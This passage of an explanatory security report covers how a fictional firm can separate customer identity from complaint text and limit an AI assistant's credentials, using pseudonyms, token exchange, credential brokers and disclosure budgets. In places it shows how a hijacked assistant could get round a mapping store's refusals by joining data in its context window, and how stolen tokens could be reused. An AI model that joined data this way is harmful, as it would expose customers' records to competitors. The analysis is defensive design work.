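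The scoring misses partial disclosures. A scenario counted as a leak only if the attacker reached the complete answer, so an attacker who narrowed a defect to three of Tarnbrook's 40 major accounts would have counted as blocked, even though a competitor could telephone all three. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a measure that would capture partial disclosures. It considers a chain of agents, each with its own private data, in which every agent works from the previous agent's output. Leakage is how much someone can infer about all the private data in the chain from the final output. It can be large even if no agent discloses its own data directly, because traces of the data survive in each output that the next agent reuses.

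The consensus defence creates a risk that its scores do not measure. To vote, the holders pool the asker's questions and the answers each holder gave. If the asker has obtained names by customer number from one holder and complaints by customer number from another, the pooled record contains both, and anyone who reads it can join them. An intruder who took over one holder would no longer need to question the others. If Tarnbrook's stores shared such a record, the company would have to guard it as closely as the links between tickets and customers.

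## How can identity, content and relationships be stored apart?

A ticket at Tarnbrook is a single row containing the customer's name and number, a contact, the product, the date and the complaint. Anyone who can read the row sees identity, content and relationships already joined. To store them apart, Tarnbrook has to split the row by column, replace the customer number with an identifier that works in only one place, and restrict access to the means of matching the pieces.

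### Splitting the ticket

The customer's name, contacts and major-account flag go into an identity store. The product, the date and the complaint go into a content store. If both stores keep the customer number, anyone who can read both can rejoin the row with a single query, so the shared number has to be removed. Tarnbrook still needs a way to link the two, because the support desk has to ring the customer back.

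Tarnbrook therefore replaces the number with a pseudonym, a string that stands for the customer and has no meaning elsewhere. Each customer gets one pseudonym in the identity store and a different one in the content store, and the mapping store holds the pairs. For an invented customer, with the pseudonyms shortened, the stores might look like this:

| Store | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | a81f, Northquay Cold Storage, major account |
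| Content | 3d07, "display reads minus 18 while the fish is thawing" |
| Mapping | a81f belongs with 3d07 |

Some relationship data never involves a customer number. An email header names the sender and recipients, so someone who can't read the message can still see who deals with whom. The sender and recipient columns should have the same protection as the pairs.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, describes two such arrangements in *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025). In the first, a company runs an app that gives medical advice, and a quality-control team checks the advice using pseudonymised records. If a patient needs a warning, the team passes the pseudonym and the message to colleagues who hold the identities and contact the patient. Tarnbrook's engineers could work the same way, since they can diagnose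 a drifting sensor without knowing whose it is. In the second, hospitals supply health records to a research data centre, and a separate trust centre, like Tarnbrook's mapping store, holds the means to match the pseudonyms.

Data protection law still applies to the records after the split. The EDPB wrote in 2025 that pseudonymised data is still personal data even when another party keeps the matching information. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that such data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026). The board's draft guidelines of July 2026 accept that the same dataset can be anonymous to a recipient without the key and personal to whoever holds the key. Tarnbrook holds all three stores, so its duties to its customers' contacts stay the same on either reading.

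### Making the pseudonyms

Tarnbrook can compute the pseudonyms with HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code. HMAC is a function that takes a secret key and an input and returns a string of fixed length. The same key and input always give the same string. Without the key, nobody can work out the string for a given input. For a customer number u and a store s, the pseudonym is

p = HMAC(K_s, u)

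where K_s is a secret key that Tarnbrook uses for store s and nowhere else. Customer 417 becomes HMAC(K_identity, 417) in the identity store and HMAC(K_content, 417) in the content store, and the two strings have nothing visible in common.

Suppose a thief copies both stores and tries to match them on pseudonyms. With 2,000 customers in each, there are 4 million pairs to compare. If the pseudonyms are 256 bits long, each pair has one chance in 2^256 of matching by accident, so the expected number of matches is

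4,000,000 / 2^256 ≈ 3 × 10^-71

and the query returns an empty table.

If Tarnbrook used one key for both stores, customer 417 would have the same pseudonym in each, and the thief could join the stores on it as easily as on the customer number. Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, in *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, make the same point about people who separate their internet connections but sign in to two services with one email address.

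The secret key also matters because anyone can run a plain hash function, which turns an input into a string without a key. A thief who knows that Tarnbrook numbers its customers from 1 to 2,000 could hash all 2,000 numbers and look up the results in the content store. *On overview of existing pseudonymisation techniques* (Drogkaris, 2021) lists the plain hash among the available methods but has an exclamation mark beside it.

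With a key, only someone who holds it can exploit this weakness, but the weakness remains. A thief with K_content can compute the pseudonyms for customer numbers 1 to 2,000 in a fraction of a second and write the customer number back on every ticket. The thief then needs only something that links numbers to names, such as a folder of invoices. With K_identity as well, the thief can join the two stores completely. All of this happens on the thief's own computer, so the mapping store receives no request and records nothing.

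Tokenisation needs no key, because software draws each pseudonym at random instead of computing it, then records it in a lookup table. (Security vendors call these random strings tokens, but they are unrelated to the access tokens that connectors use.) The thief cannot recompute the pseudonyms and must either copy the table or request links from the mapping store. The store can count and limit those requests. At 20 an hour, collecting all 2,000 links would take 100 hours, which gives somebody at Tarnbrook a chance to notice.

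An HMAC key is short enough for an engineer to paste into a configuration file by mistake, and if it leaks, Tarnbrook has to choose a new key and rewrite every row. A lookup table is harder to leak by accident, but if Tarnbrook loses it the links are gone, so the table needs backups, and each backup needs the same protection. A company that prefers HMAC can keep the key inside a separate service that computes pseudonyms on request and never releases the key. The service can also limit requests, as a lookup table can.

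New tickets are a weak point in both methods because the software that receives them handles the customer's name and complaint together before it can separate them. An intruder in that software can read tickets as they arrive. Tarnbrook can keep the other 12,000 out of reach by letting the software add records to the stores but not read them.

### Testing for independent control

Separate stores help only if they are under independent control, meaning that an attacker with the credentials to open one cannot use them to get any data from another.

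To test whether two stores are separate, an administrator starts with the credentials for one and adds every other credential they can be used to obtain. If the content store holds a ticket in which an engineer typed the mapping store's password, that password joins the collection. So does any account whose password the holder can reset, and any encryption key the holder may request. When nothing new turns up, the administrator checks whether the collection opens the other store. The test has to run in both directions, because tickets may contain a password for the mapping store even if the mapping store holds only pseudonyms and gives no access to the content store.

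Tarnbrook could separate its stores in four ways. A cloud tenant (last row) is one customer's isolated part of a cloud service, with its own users and administrators.

| Arrangement | What one stolen application login opens | What still opens everything |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables, one shared login | Every table | That same login |
| Separate database accounts on one server | One table | The database administrator's account, or control of the server |
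| Separate accounts and encryption keys | One store | Any account that may request all the keys |
| Separate cloud tenants | One store | An administrator or sign-in service common to the tenants |

A shared login defeats this separation completely, and much business software uses one. The application signs in to the database once, under its own name, and serves all its users through that connection. The database allows a query that joins every complaint to its sender just as it allows a request for one complaint, because both come from a login that may read all the tables. Even if Tarnbrook split its columns perfectly and gave every customer a random pseudonym, a thief with that login could match identity to content through the mapping table in one query.

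A database that encrypts its files usually decrypts them for any login with permission to read, so the encryption protects against theft of the disk but not against an attacker with a working login. Separate keys give independent control only if a different account has to request each one.

Separate tenants will not keep the data apart if Tarnbrook gives the assistant a standing credential for each one. An intruder on the assistant's host would find all the credentials in one place, as the Drift attacker found mail and customer-record tokens together. Tarnbrook therefore needs to split the assistant's credentials as well as the stores.

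### What the design assumes about collusion

In security research, parties collude when they pool what each of them holds. Every version of this design depends on the parties not colluding, though the versions differ in who the parties are.

Earlier proposals for storing a database with untrusted outside providers encrypted the data, which made queries slow. In *Two Can Keep a Secret*, Aggarwal, Bawa and colleagues (2005) instead divide the data between two servers so that the contents of either one alone do not breach privacy. This guarantee no longer holds if the providers share their data with each other. In *Distributing Data for Secure Database Services*, Ganapathy, Thomas and colleagues (2012) also store the data at multiple servers.

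Database designers call this kind of division fragmentation. Network engineers reached a similar design while trying to stop internet providers and websites from seeing both who a user was and what the user did. *The Decoupling Principle* (Schmitt, Iyengar and colleagues, 2022) traces its rule, "always separating who you are from what you do", back to the cryptographer David Chaum's work in the 1980s. The paper divides the rule into architectural decoupling, which separates a system's functions, such as checking that someone may use a network and carrying their traffic, and institutional decoupling, which gives the remaining information to separate organisations that will not collude.

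"The Decoupling Principle" tests whether a system is decoupled by listing every party and recording whether it knows a sensitive identity, sensitive data, or both. A system passes if only the user knows both. Apple's iCloud Private Relay passes because it sends web traffic through two relays, the first run by Apple and the second by another company. Apple's relay knows the user's network address but can't read the request, while the other relay may learn which site the user wants but not who is asking. A virtual private network (VPN) fails because the provider's server sees the user's address and activity together, so using one only changes which company the user has to trust.

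Tarnbrook's stores pass the same test. The identity store holds names but no complaints, the content store holds complaints with no names except any that appear in the text, and the mapping store holds pairs of strings that are meaningless on their own. Like the VPN server, an assistant with connectors to all three can link names to complaints, and so can whoever controls it.

Schmitt and colleagues accept that their systems often depend on organisations not colluding, and say that an ideal design would not. But they see a legal benefit in dividing information between companies. Two companies that each hold half would have to break the law to combine it, and neither can hand over the half it lacks. Tarnbrook gets little of this benefit, because one company owns all the stores and can lawfully order its own staff to combine them.

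Kühlewind and colleagues describe the same principle, which they call privacy partitioning, in RFC 9614, published by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet protocols. The approach depends on the separate parties not colluding, which no technical protocol can currently guarantee. They suggest contracts that forbid sharing, audits, and more partitions, so that more parties would have to collude. They also warn that each added partition can bring in another party to trust. A fourth or fifth store at Tarnbrook would mean more administrators and passwords, and would add little protection if the same two people ran all of them.

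Collusion inside a company usually means that one person or program gains access to several stores, rather than that employees conspire. One administrator may have rights over two stores, or one attacker may steal two keys. A hijacked assistant can also collect from each store in turn without any dishonest employee. The independent-control test therefore traces credentials, because assigning the stores to different people does not by itself keep the data apart.

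The evidence for partitioning is mostly analytical. Schmitt and colleagues assess each system by working out who knows what, without trying to attack it. RFC 9614 says that many of the protocols are new and that their use at internet scale remains to be seen. Both works also concern a user hiding from a service, whereas Tarnbrook wants to limit a tool it runs itself.

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Bruce Schneier proposes keeping personal data in stores separate from the AI systems that use it. One reason is that building AI systems and protecting data require different expertise, and separation lets each group improve its own system without waiting for the other. The owner of a store would decide who sees which part of it and could check later who had seen it. Schneier is writing about personal assistants and has a stake in the idea, since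 he works at Inrupt, which develops such stores.

His proposal separates the data from the assistant but not the identity from the content, since each store would hold a detailed dossier on one person. Tarnbrook needs both separations. Schneier also asks that a store resist write attacks, in which someone adds or alters data. This is especially important for a mapping store. An attacker who could change links but not read complaints could attach Northquay's ticket pseudonym to their own customer account. Tarnbrook would then send them Northquay's fault reports as part of ordinary customer service.

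### Names inside the text

Column splitting cannot separate identity from content within a single column. A ticket's text is one column, and customers can put anything in it. "This is Marta at Northquay, the display on unit 6 is wrong again" puts the customer's identity in the content store, however Tarnbrook stores the customer number. Kühlewind and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks. A relay can hide a user's network address from a server that collects crash reports, but a report that contains the user's email address still identifies the sender.

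The usual method is redaction, which removes or replaces identifying words before the text reaches the content store. Pattern rules find text in a regular format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Name recognition uses a trained model to label words as people, organisations or places. Tarnbrook can also search each ticket for the 2,000 customer names it already knows, which is the most dependable way to find those names but can't find any others. If the software replaces each name with the same placeholder every time it appears, an engineer can still follow a ticket in which two people disagree about a reading.

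Redaction misses misspellings, nicknames (a search for "Northquay Cold Storage" won't find "the Northquay lot"), and company logos in screenshots. It can also remove too much. If Tarnbrook has a customer called Frost Brothers, a clumsy rule will delete "frost" from every complaint about frost on a sensor. Serial numbers are harder to handle because engineers need them to trace a faulty batch, but delivery records show which customer received each unit. Tarnbrook could keep the batch number in the text and move the serial number to the mapping store.

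Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, a law firm's digest, says a company should also watch for indirect identifiers, which may single out a person without naming them, and should delete, generalise or randomise them. That is manageable for a column of birth dates, but in a complaint about the new freezer hall at a named port, the identifying detail may also be the technical detail the engineer needs. Tests of linkage without the mapping store can measure how well an attacker could exploit such details.

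A single name missed during redaction identifies all of that customer's tickets, because they share one pseudonym in the content store. Suppose each of the 12,000 tickets contains one customer name and redaction removes 99% of the names. If customers average six tickets each and the 120 missed names belong to different customers, they would reveal the senders of about 720 tickets.

Tarnbrook can prevent the spread by giving every ticket its own pseudonym, for example by including the ticket number t in the input:

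p = HMAC(K_content, u, t)

A missed name then exposes one ticket. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes such choices as pseudonymisation policies, which range from deterministic to fully randomised. The drawback at Tarnbrook is that an engineer can no longer see that five failures came from the same warehouse, which may point to their cause. The mapping store also grows from 2,000 links to 12,000.

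Language models can redact text better than pattern rules can, but the same ability helps attackers recover what was redacted. Langiu (2026) argues in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* that simple name recognition is no longer enough, because models can infer sensitive facts from text that looks harmless. The paper proposes using a small model, run on the organisation's own hardware, to rewrite each prompt before it goes to an outside model.

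His evidence is thin. The abstract reports complete success in removing personal secrets on 1,000 samples, but the body of the paper describes 40 generated prompts with 140 planted secrets. It also reports that one of the small models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, failed. The abstract gives no success rate for institutional secrets, such as Tarnbrook's unannounced defects.

The machine that redacts the text has to read the original, with the name and the complaint together. Tarnbrook has to include that machine in the independent-control test and decide what happens to the originals. If it keeps them in case of a dispute, it needs a sealed store for them, because they hold names and complaints together, as the unsplit ticket system did.

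### What each attacker gets

The design protects best against **stolen credentials**. A thief with the content store's key can identify who sent a complaint only if redaction failed or the text itself identifies the sender. The identity store's key exposes 2,000 names and the 40 major accounts, which would still be useful to a competitor. The mapping store's credential alone exposes only pairs of strings. To build the grid of major accounts and defects, the thief needs the defect reports and a way to join the other stores, so the protection holds only if Tarnbrook's stores pass the independent-control test. A leaked HMAC key would remove much of that protection.

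Storing the data apart does not by itself protect against **hijacked instructions**, because every store will accept a request that carries the head of support's permissions. The mapping store is still useful because it gives Tarnbrook one place to refuse such requests. Whether it refuses them depends on its release conditions, which are a matter of authorisation rather than storage.

If Tarnbrook leaves a working credential for every store on the host, an intruder who takes over the host can copy all the stores and rebuild the ticket system. If the mapping store's credential is kept somewhere else, the intruder can't rebuild the whole set of links, but can still read any names and complaints that the assistant has in memory together, including a finished grid.

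## How should an assistant's credentials be split?

To split the assistant's credentials, Tarnbrook has to decide whose authority the assistant uses when it opens a data store, how long that authority lasts, and where the credential is kept in the meantime.

### Three ways of granting access

The assistant can borrow the permissions of the person who is asking, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does.

Alternatively, the assistant can have its own account, so that every store receives requests from the same account whoever typed the question. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named human owner. Without one, investigators may learn which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call. Tallam criticises both arrangements, because an agent that inherits all of a user's authority has more than its task requires, while an agent limited to its own account may have too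 little to finish the task.

A third option is for the assistant to start with no access to any store and receive a short-lived credential for one task and one store. It can still have a permanent identity, which it uses only to request these credentials. Microsoft likewise advises companies to keep the agent's identity stable and limit how long its permissions last.

| The assistant holds | A thief who copies one credential gets | A hijacker gets | An intruder on the host gets |
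|---|---|---|---|
| The user's permissions | What that employee may open in the connected system | Everything that employee may open | Everything that any employee with a token on the host may open |
| Its own account | Everything the account may open | The same, even in a recruit's session, unless the software also checks who is asking | The same |
| A token for one task and one store | Some records in one store, for a few minutes | The stores opened for that task | The tokens in use, and later ones while the intruder stays |

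The entries for the one-task token are true only if the assistant can't simply request more tokens.

### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the head of support asks which of September's complaints could come from the sensor-drift defect. To answer, the assistant needs the content store and the defect tracker, but not customer names or the links in the mapping store.

Two extensions to OAuth let Tarnbrook issue credentials this narrow. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade a token it already has for one suited to the next step. Resource indicators (RFC 8707) let the program state which service the new token is for, known as the token's audience. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists both among the mechanisms available to agents, along with a third extension that adds structured details, such as a date range, to the permission.

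The exchange for the September question would run as follows:

1. The head of support signs in, and the assistant's software receives a token that identifies her. No store accepts this token.
2. The software sends it to Tarnbrook's token server, with proof of the software's own identity, and asks to read September's tickets in the content store.
3. The token server checks that she may read those tickets and that the assistant may request them for her. It then signs a new token and returns it.
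4. The software presents the new token to the content store, which checks the signature, audience, scope and expiry before running the search.
5. The software returns to the token server for a second token, whose audience is the defect tracker.

The token for the content store would contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Person | Head of support |
| Acting for her | Tarnbrook's assistant |
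| Audience | Content store |
| Scope | Read tickets, September only |
| Expiry | 10:05, five minutes after issue |

Suppose somebody presents this token to the defect tracker at 10:02. The signature is genuine, the token has not expired, and the head of support may read defect reports. The tracker must still refuse, because the token's audience is the content store. The content store receives a token like this with every request, so an intruder there could collect these tokens. If the tracker ignored the audience, the intruder could use them to read the defect reports, and the two stores would fail the independent-control test. Microsoft similarly advises every service to check a token's claims and scope on each call, without relying on the software that sent it.

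A failed exchange should stop the request. Tallam describes a production system whose gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When it failed, it silently gave the session global scope, so users could reach resources outside their workspace. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. Tarnbrook would recreate the fault if its assistant fell back on an old key that opens every store whenever the token server was down.

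Many assistants reach company systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. Its authorisation rules also build on OAuth, but they are optional, according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026). The paper cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. Limiting a token's permissions does not protect a server that accepts requests from anyone.

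### Counting the joins

Among n stores there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that somebody could join. After the split, Tarnbrook's assistant connects to the identity, content and mapping stores, mail, shared files and the defect tracker. With a calendar and an invoicing system added, it has eight:

8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs

The September question uses two stores, so it allows one pair. The grid of major accounts and defects needs the identity, mapping and content stores and the tracker, so it allows six pairs.

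The count measures how many combinations an attacker could try, not how much harm each would do. Joining the calendar to the invoices, for example, may reveal nothing of interest. An intruder can also stay on the host while the assistant runs several tasks. After four tasks that use non-overlapping pairs of stores, the intruder can try all 28 joins among the eight stores on whatever records those tasks retrieved.

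Short-lived tokens lose most of their value if the token server grants every request. An intruder on the host has the assistant's proof of identity and the head of support's sign-in token, and could use them to request a token for each of the eight stores. Each token would be narrow, correctly addressed and valid for only five minutes, but together they would give the intruder everything she is allowed to see. The assistant's own credential would therefore fail the independent-control test.

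To prevent this, the token server needs information that the assistant cannot make up. For example, it could issue tokens only for a task that the head of support has confirmed on a separate device, and only for the stores listed there. Tarnbrook could also give the mapping store its own token server, with a different administrator.

### Tying tokens to the task

Even a narrow scope usually permits a type of action rather than one particular action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. Under OAuth the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, so a hijacked agent could send a different sum to somebody else.

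In PAuth, each service works out for itself which calls the task requires. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000. A language model at the bank translates this request into a short program, and ordinary code then extracts the one transfer that the bank should expect. The card company signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $1,200, the bank accepts a transfer of $300 to the card company. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay somebody else, the bank asks the user first.

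Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 deliberately incorrect calls, which, for instance, changed a recipient or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and asked the user, who could still approve the call by mistake. In their original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks also triggered a question, but none did after the researchers rewrote the vague ones to state every detail. The incorrect calls differed from the expected ones in ways that an exact comparison should catch, so the perfect score mainly shows that the models translated these tasks correctly.

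This method suits Tarnbrook's question about September poorly. The assistant has to read the defect report before it can choose search words, and PAuth prompts the user whenever a value depends on a model's judgement. Each store would also need a language model and would receive the text of the task. If the head of support asked about "Northquay's tickets", the content store would receive the customer's name, which Tarnbrook had moved to the identity store.

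Prakash addresses a different problem, in which one agent hands part of a task to another. With token exchange, the first agent must request each narrower token from the token server, whereas the holder of one of Prakash's tokens can narrow it without contacting a server. In one example, a person's system issues a token for search and email, with a $5 budget and a 30-minute expiry. The first agent adds a signed block that limits the second agent to search and $1. The search service checks the whole chain and rejects any block that would widen the permissions set by the one before it. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which one agent limits a token to project data and the next limits it to reading.

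Prakash's software rejected all 600 scripted attacks, 100 in each of six categories. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. One of the two it missed was a handover with no stated purpose, which counts as an attack only because Prakash's rules require a purpose. The tests show that the software enforces its rules, but they ran on one machine, not in a working company. A thief can still reuse a copied token until it expires, and version 1 has no working revocation service. The first agent also keeps its wider token after giving another agent a narrower one, so an intruder on the first agent's host still has the wider access.

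### Credential brokers

A token server still leaves short-lived credentials with the assistant, and some systems accept only a long-lived key. A credential broker is a separate service that stores such keys. The model names a connector and describes the request, and the broker attaches the key, sends the request and returns the result. The key never enters the context window, so an attack like EchoLeak, which took data from there, cannot take the key.

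*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell configuration file contained 12 API keys, and any program on the machine could read a file with all of that agent's stored credentials. Maiti's solution is to put a broker in a separate container beside each agent, so an intruder in the agent's container could send requests through the broker but could not copy the keys.

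Maiti's abstract reports results from a 90-day deployment of the whole design, but according to the body, the company was still migrating to the system that includes the broker. The dated steps in the body cover only about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that keys get stored carelessly, but no evidence of how well the broker works. The audit also relied on an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, and Maiti acknowledges that this access made the agent the most valuable target in the fleet.

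*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a working broker, Corvic Security Vault. The researchers all work for Corvic, which makes the broker, and they ran the tests in their own account on 27 September 2026. They placed test code where an agent's code would run and gave it one connector at a time, first to a service with economic data and then to GitHub, where programmers store code.

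The code searched for the keys in its environment, in 12 usual file locations and in its own outgoing requests. It also contacted three websites that echo the requests they receive, to check whether the broker attached a key to requests for the wrong address. As a control, it made a GitHub request that could succeed only if the broker supplied the key. That request succeeded, and the code found no keys. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

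The economic data connector did not work because the broker sent the key in a part of the request where the service didn't look. The only evidence that the broker can use a key while hiding it therefore comes from GitHub. The researchers did not test redirects, an attack on a service the broker trusts, or the separation between customers. They also say their search could miss keys in unfamiliar formats.

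The researchers rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, but the difference makes sense. A broker stops a thief from copying the key, but a hijacked assistant can still ask the broker to fetch every ticket the key allows.

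A broker also puts many keys in one place, as Drift did with its customers' tokens. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which the AI platform Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised them to replace their keys. Tarnbrook should therefore keep the mapping store's key out of the broker that serves the other stores.

### Answering in a shared channel

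So far, each answer has gone only to the person who asked. If the head of support asks her question in a group chat, everyone there sees the reply, but the stores have checked only her permissions. Okta, which sells identity software, repeats an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, in which a finance chief adds an assistant to a Slack channel under their own sign-in. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the assistant opens files that the finance chief is allowed to read and reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel.

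Okta's solution is to retrieve only what every reader may see. If R(p) is the set of records that person p may read, the assistant may use

R(p1) ∩ R(p2) ∩ ... ∩ R(pn)

where p1 to pn are the people in the channel. Suppose Tarnbrook's channel contains the head of support, who may read every ticket and defect report, and a contractor who may read 300 tickets and no defect reports. The assistant may then use at most those 300 tickets. The limit has to apply before retrieval. If the assistant fetched everything and filtered its answer afterwards, an intruder on the host could read the rest, and a hijacker might find a way round the filter.

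The token server should get the list of members from the chat system, since a hijacked assistant could leave people off the list. It also needs a rule for people who join later and read old messages. In a large channel, there may be almost no records that every member is allowed to see, and staff may then move the assistant to private chats.

Okta presents EchoLeak as an example of the same problem, but Okta's solution would not have stopped that attack because the attacker's server would not have been on any membership list. The rule also covers individual records, not combinations of them, so engineers who are all allowed to read the tickets and defect reports could still receive a join of the two that nobody has approved.

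### Revocation by time and by number of uses

If Tarnbrook discovers that a token has been stolen, it has to stop that token from working. A store that checks only the signature and expiry date will still accept the token after the token server cancels it. Tarnbrook can limit the damage by making tokens expire after a fixed time or number of uses.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares these limits in a simulation. Parakhin is an engineer at Okta. With a time limit, the number of unauthorised operations after cancellation can reach

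speed × remaining lifetime

An agent that makes 100 requests a second could make 30,000 with a five-minute token, enough to copy Tarnbrook's 12,000 tickets one at a time. If the token were limited to 50 uses, the agent could make at most 50 requests.

The simulation counts unauthorised operations under four methods. In the first scenario, one agent makes 100 requests per time step. In the second, ten agents at a bank each act in about half the time steps.

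| Method | One fast agent | Ten slow agents, average |
|---|---|---|
| Token expires after a fixed time | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Agent checks for cancellation at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Server tells agents at once | 500 | 14.9 |
| Token expires after a fixed number of uses | 50 | 32.3 |

The fast agent's results follow from the settings. Its token lasted 60 steps, which gives 100 × 60 = 6,000, and the use limit of 50 gives 50. For the slow agents, a use limit was no better than a time limit, and immediate notice worked best. A use limit is therefore most useful when requests are fast, as they are for an assistant or a thief with a script. Renewing a token after every 50 requests adds a check to 2% of them.

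In the simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for renewal when its allowance runs out. A thief would ignore that count, so Tarnbrook's stores would have to do the counting. Parakhin also notes that the limit covers the number of operations and not the harm they do. With batches as large as those in the Drift theft, two uses would empty Tarnbrook's content store. If the store returned at most 20 tickets per request, 50 uses would expose no more than 1,000. Cancelling the token would not recover tickets the thief had already copied.

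## Who authorises a join, and under what conditions?

A token identifies the requester to Tarnbrook's mapping store and limits how long access lasts. The store still needs a release condition, a rule for when it will link a customer to a ticket. The fullest published proposal for such rules is Das's Internet-Draft, in which each store decides separately and a counter limits how much data can leave. Some older, simpler rules provide some of the same controls.

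### What a request has to state

In Das's design the assistant needs a permit for each join. (His names are Reconstruction Authorization Object for the permit and vaults for the stores.) The permit names a purpose, a list of fields and an association scope, which is the kind of relationship the join may form. His sample permit contains these entries:

| Part of the permit | Sample value |
|---|---|
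| Purpose | Ticket triage |
| Fields | Ticket summary, customer tier |
| Association scope | Customer to open ticket |
| Session and epoch | Session 441, epoch 17 |
| Software | The company's assistant, attestation "ok" |
| Use count | 1 |
| Budgets left | Disclosure 3, inference 1 |

The epoch is a counter that goes up when a policy or a project's membership changes, which invalidates older permits. Attestation is evidence from a machine about which software it is running. The permit works only for one session and one piece of software, so a thief gains little by copying it to another computer.

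The join runs in five steps:

1. An authorisation service checks the request and issues or refuses the permit.
2. The identity and content stores check the permit against their own rules. Under the sample permit, the content store may release a ticket's summary but must refuse to release the engineers' note on the root cause.
3. The mapping store checks whether the scope covers the relationship. Permission to read both sides is not enough.
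4. A separate service combines the released pieces into a temporary view that holds only the permitted fields.
5. The model works from the view and has no connection to the stores.

If one store denies the request or does not respond, the join fails, and nobody can complete it later in the same session under a different purpose.

### The allowed case

Das's example of a permitted join is a ticket summary for the company's lawyers. Suppose Northquay claims compensation from Tarnbrook for a spoiled load of fish, and Tarnbrook's in-house lawyer asks what Northquay reported. The identity store releases the words "major account" without the name, which the lawyer already knows. The content store releases "display reads minus 18 while the fish is thawing". The mapping store confirms that the two pseudonyms belong to the same customer. The model writes its summary from that one joined row, a check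 outside the assistant approves the text, and the mail gateway sends it once.

The sample permit lists two fields and one kind of relationship, but no customer and no number of records. Read literally, it covers the summary and tier of every open ticket at Tarnbrook, and its use count of 1 is no protection if one use can return them all. Tarnbrook should also limit which records the permit covers, which for the lawyer's question would be Northquay's tickets only.

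### The refused case

In the draft's refused case, an attacker makes a version of the grid request and wants the result mailed out of the company. The mapping store refuses the request because no scope covers both customers and unreleased defects. If the model produces the report anyway, the check on its output should find the forbidden relationship and stop the mail.

At Tarnbrook, a hijacker in the head of support's session might be able to get the grid without sending any store a request that breaks its rules. The mapping store links customers to tickets but holds nothing about defects, because the model matches tickets to defects itself. The hijacked assistant can request the links between customers and open tickets, giving ticket triage as the purpose. It can then request the six defect reports, which the head of support is allowed to read, and match the two sets in its context window.

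Das's refusal works when the attacker has to ask for the forbidden join by name. Otherwise, protection depends entirely on the output check, unless the stores take account of what the session has already read. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of AI systems that query databases, finds the same gap in existing guards, which check one call at a time and never track the total a session has disclosed.

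### Disclosure and inference budgets

Das tries to limit cumulative leakage with two counters. A company should keep these counters outside the assistant's host so that an intruder cannot reset them.

The disclosure budget limits how much content may leave during a session, a project or a longer period. It falls when the assistant releases something, so an assistant that drafts ten reports and sends none has used none of it. Once the budget reaches zero, the assistant can release nothing more, even to answer an acceptable question.

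The inference budget covers conclusions that no store holds, such as a launch date that a reader could deduce from a summary. Software outside the assistant scores each output for relationships beyond the permitted scope. Repeated near misses should use up the budget faster than one narrow summary, and opening a new chat must not restore it for the same person and data.

A disclosure budget can count fields, records, lengths of text or classified items, and the choice of unit matters a great deal. Suppose a hijacked assistant has built Tarnbrook's grid, the output check has missed it, and the company allows 3 units a day. This daily limit is hypothetical, since the 3 in the sample permit has no unit or period.

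| One unit covers | Units in the whole grid | Days to take the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 | 1 |
| One account with its defects | 40 | 14 |
| One name or one yes-or-no cell | 280 | 94 |

If the company counts reports, the budget gives no protection. If it counts accounts, the theft takes two weeks, but a competitor would ask for the three largest accounts first and have them on the first day. Counting single cells makes the theft very slow, but it slows the head of support just as much, because an answer on her screen also counts as a release. She and the attacker share the same budget, so an attacker who can't steal anything useful can still use it up and leave her without an assistant until the next day.

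An intruder can read tickets in the host's memory without a release. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the assistant makes 30 joins a day and each view holds 20 tickets. The intruder could then read up to 600 tickets a day, and all 12,000 in 20 days, while the disclosure budget records only the answers that went out. The intruder's copies remain after the sessions end and the views expire. Tarnbrook would need another counter, in the stores, that falls with every read.

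A more basic problem with the inference budget is that nobody has a settled method for scoring an inference. Das says the checking software should score or classify the leak, but does not say how. Suppose the assistant writes "ring Northquay before the 14th". The sentence mentions no defect, yet a competitor who knows the trade might guess that an announcement is coming. One scorer could pass the sentence and another block it, and Tarnbrook could not tell which was right.

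Automated permission checks have also done badly on unclear cases. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which missed 81.0% of the actions it should have caught in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The evaluators tested actions rather than hints in a text, but judging how much a sentence reveals is unlikely to be easier than judging whether somebody has authorised an action.

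### Who states the purpose

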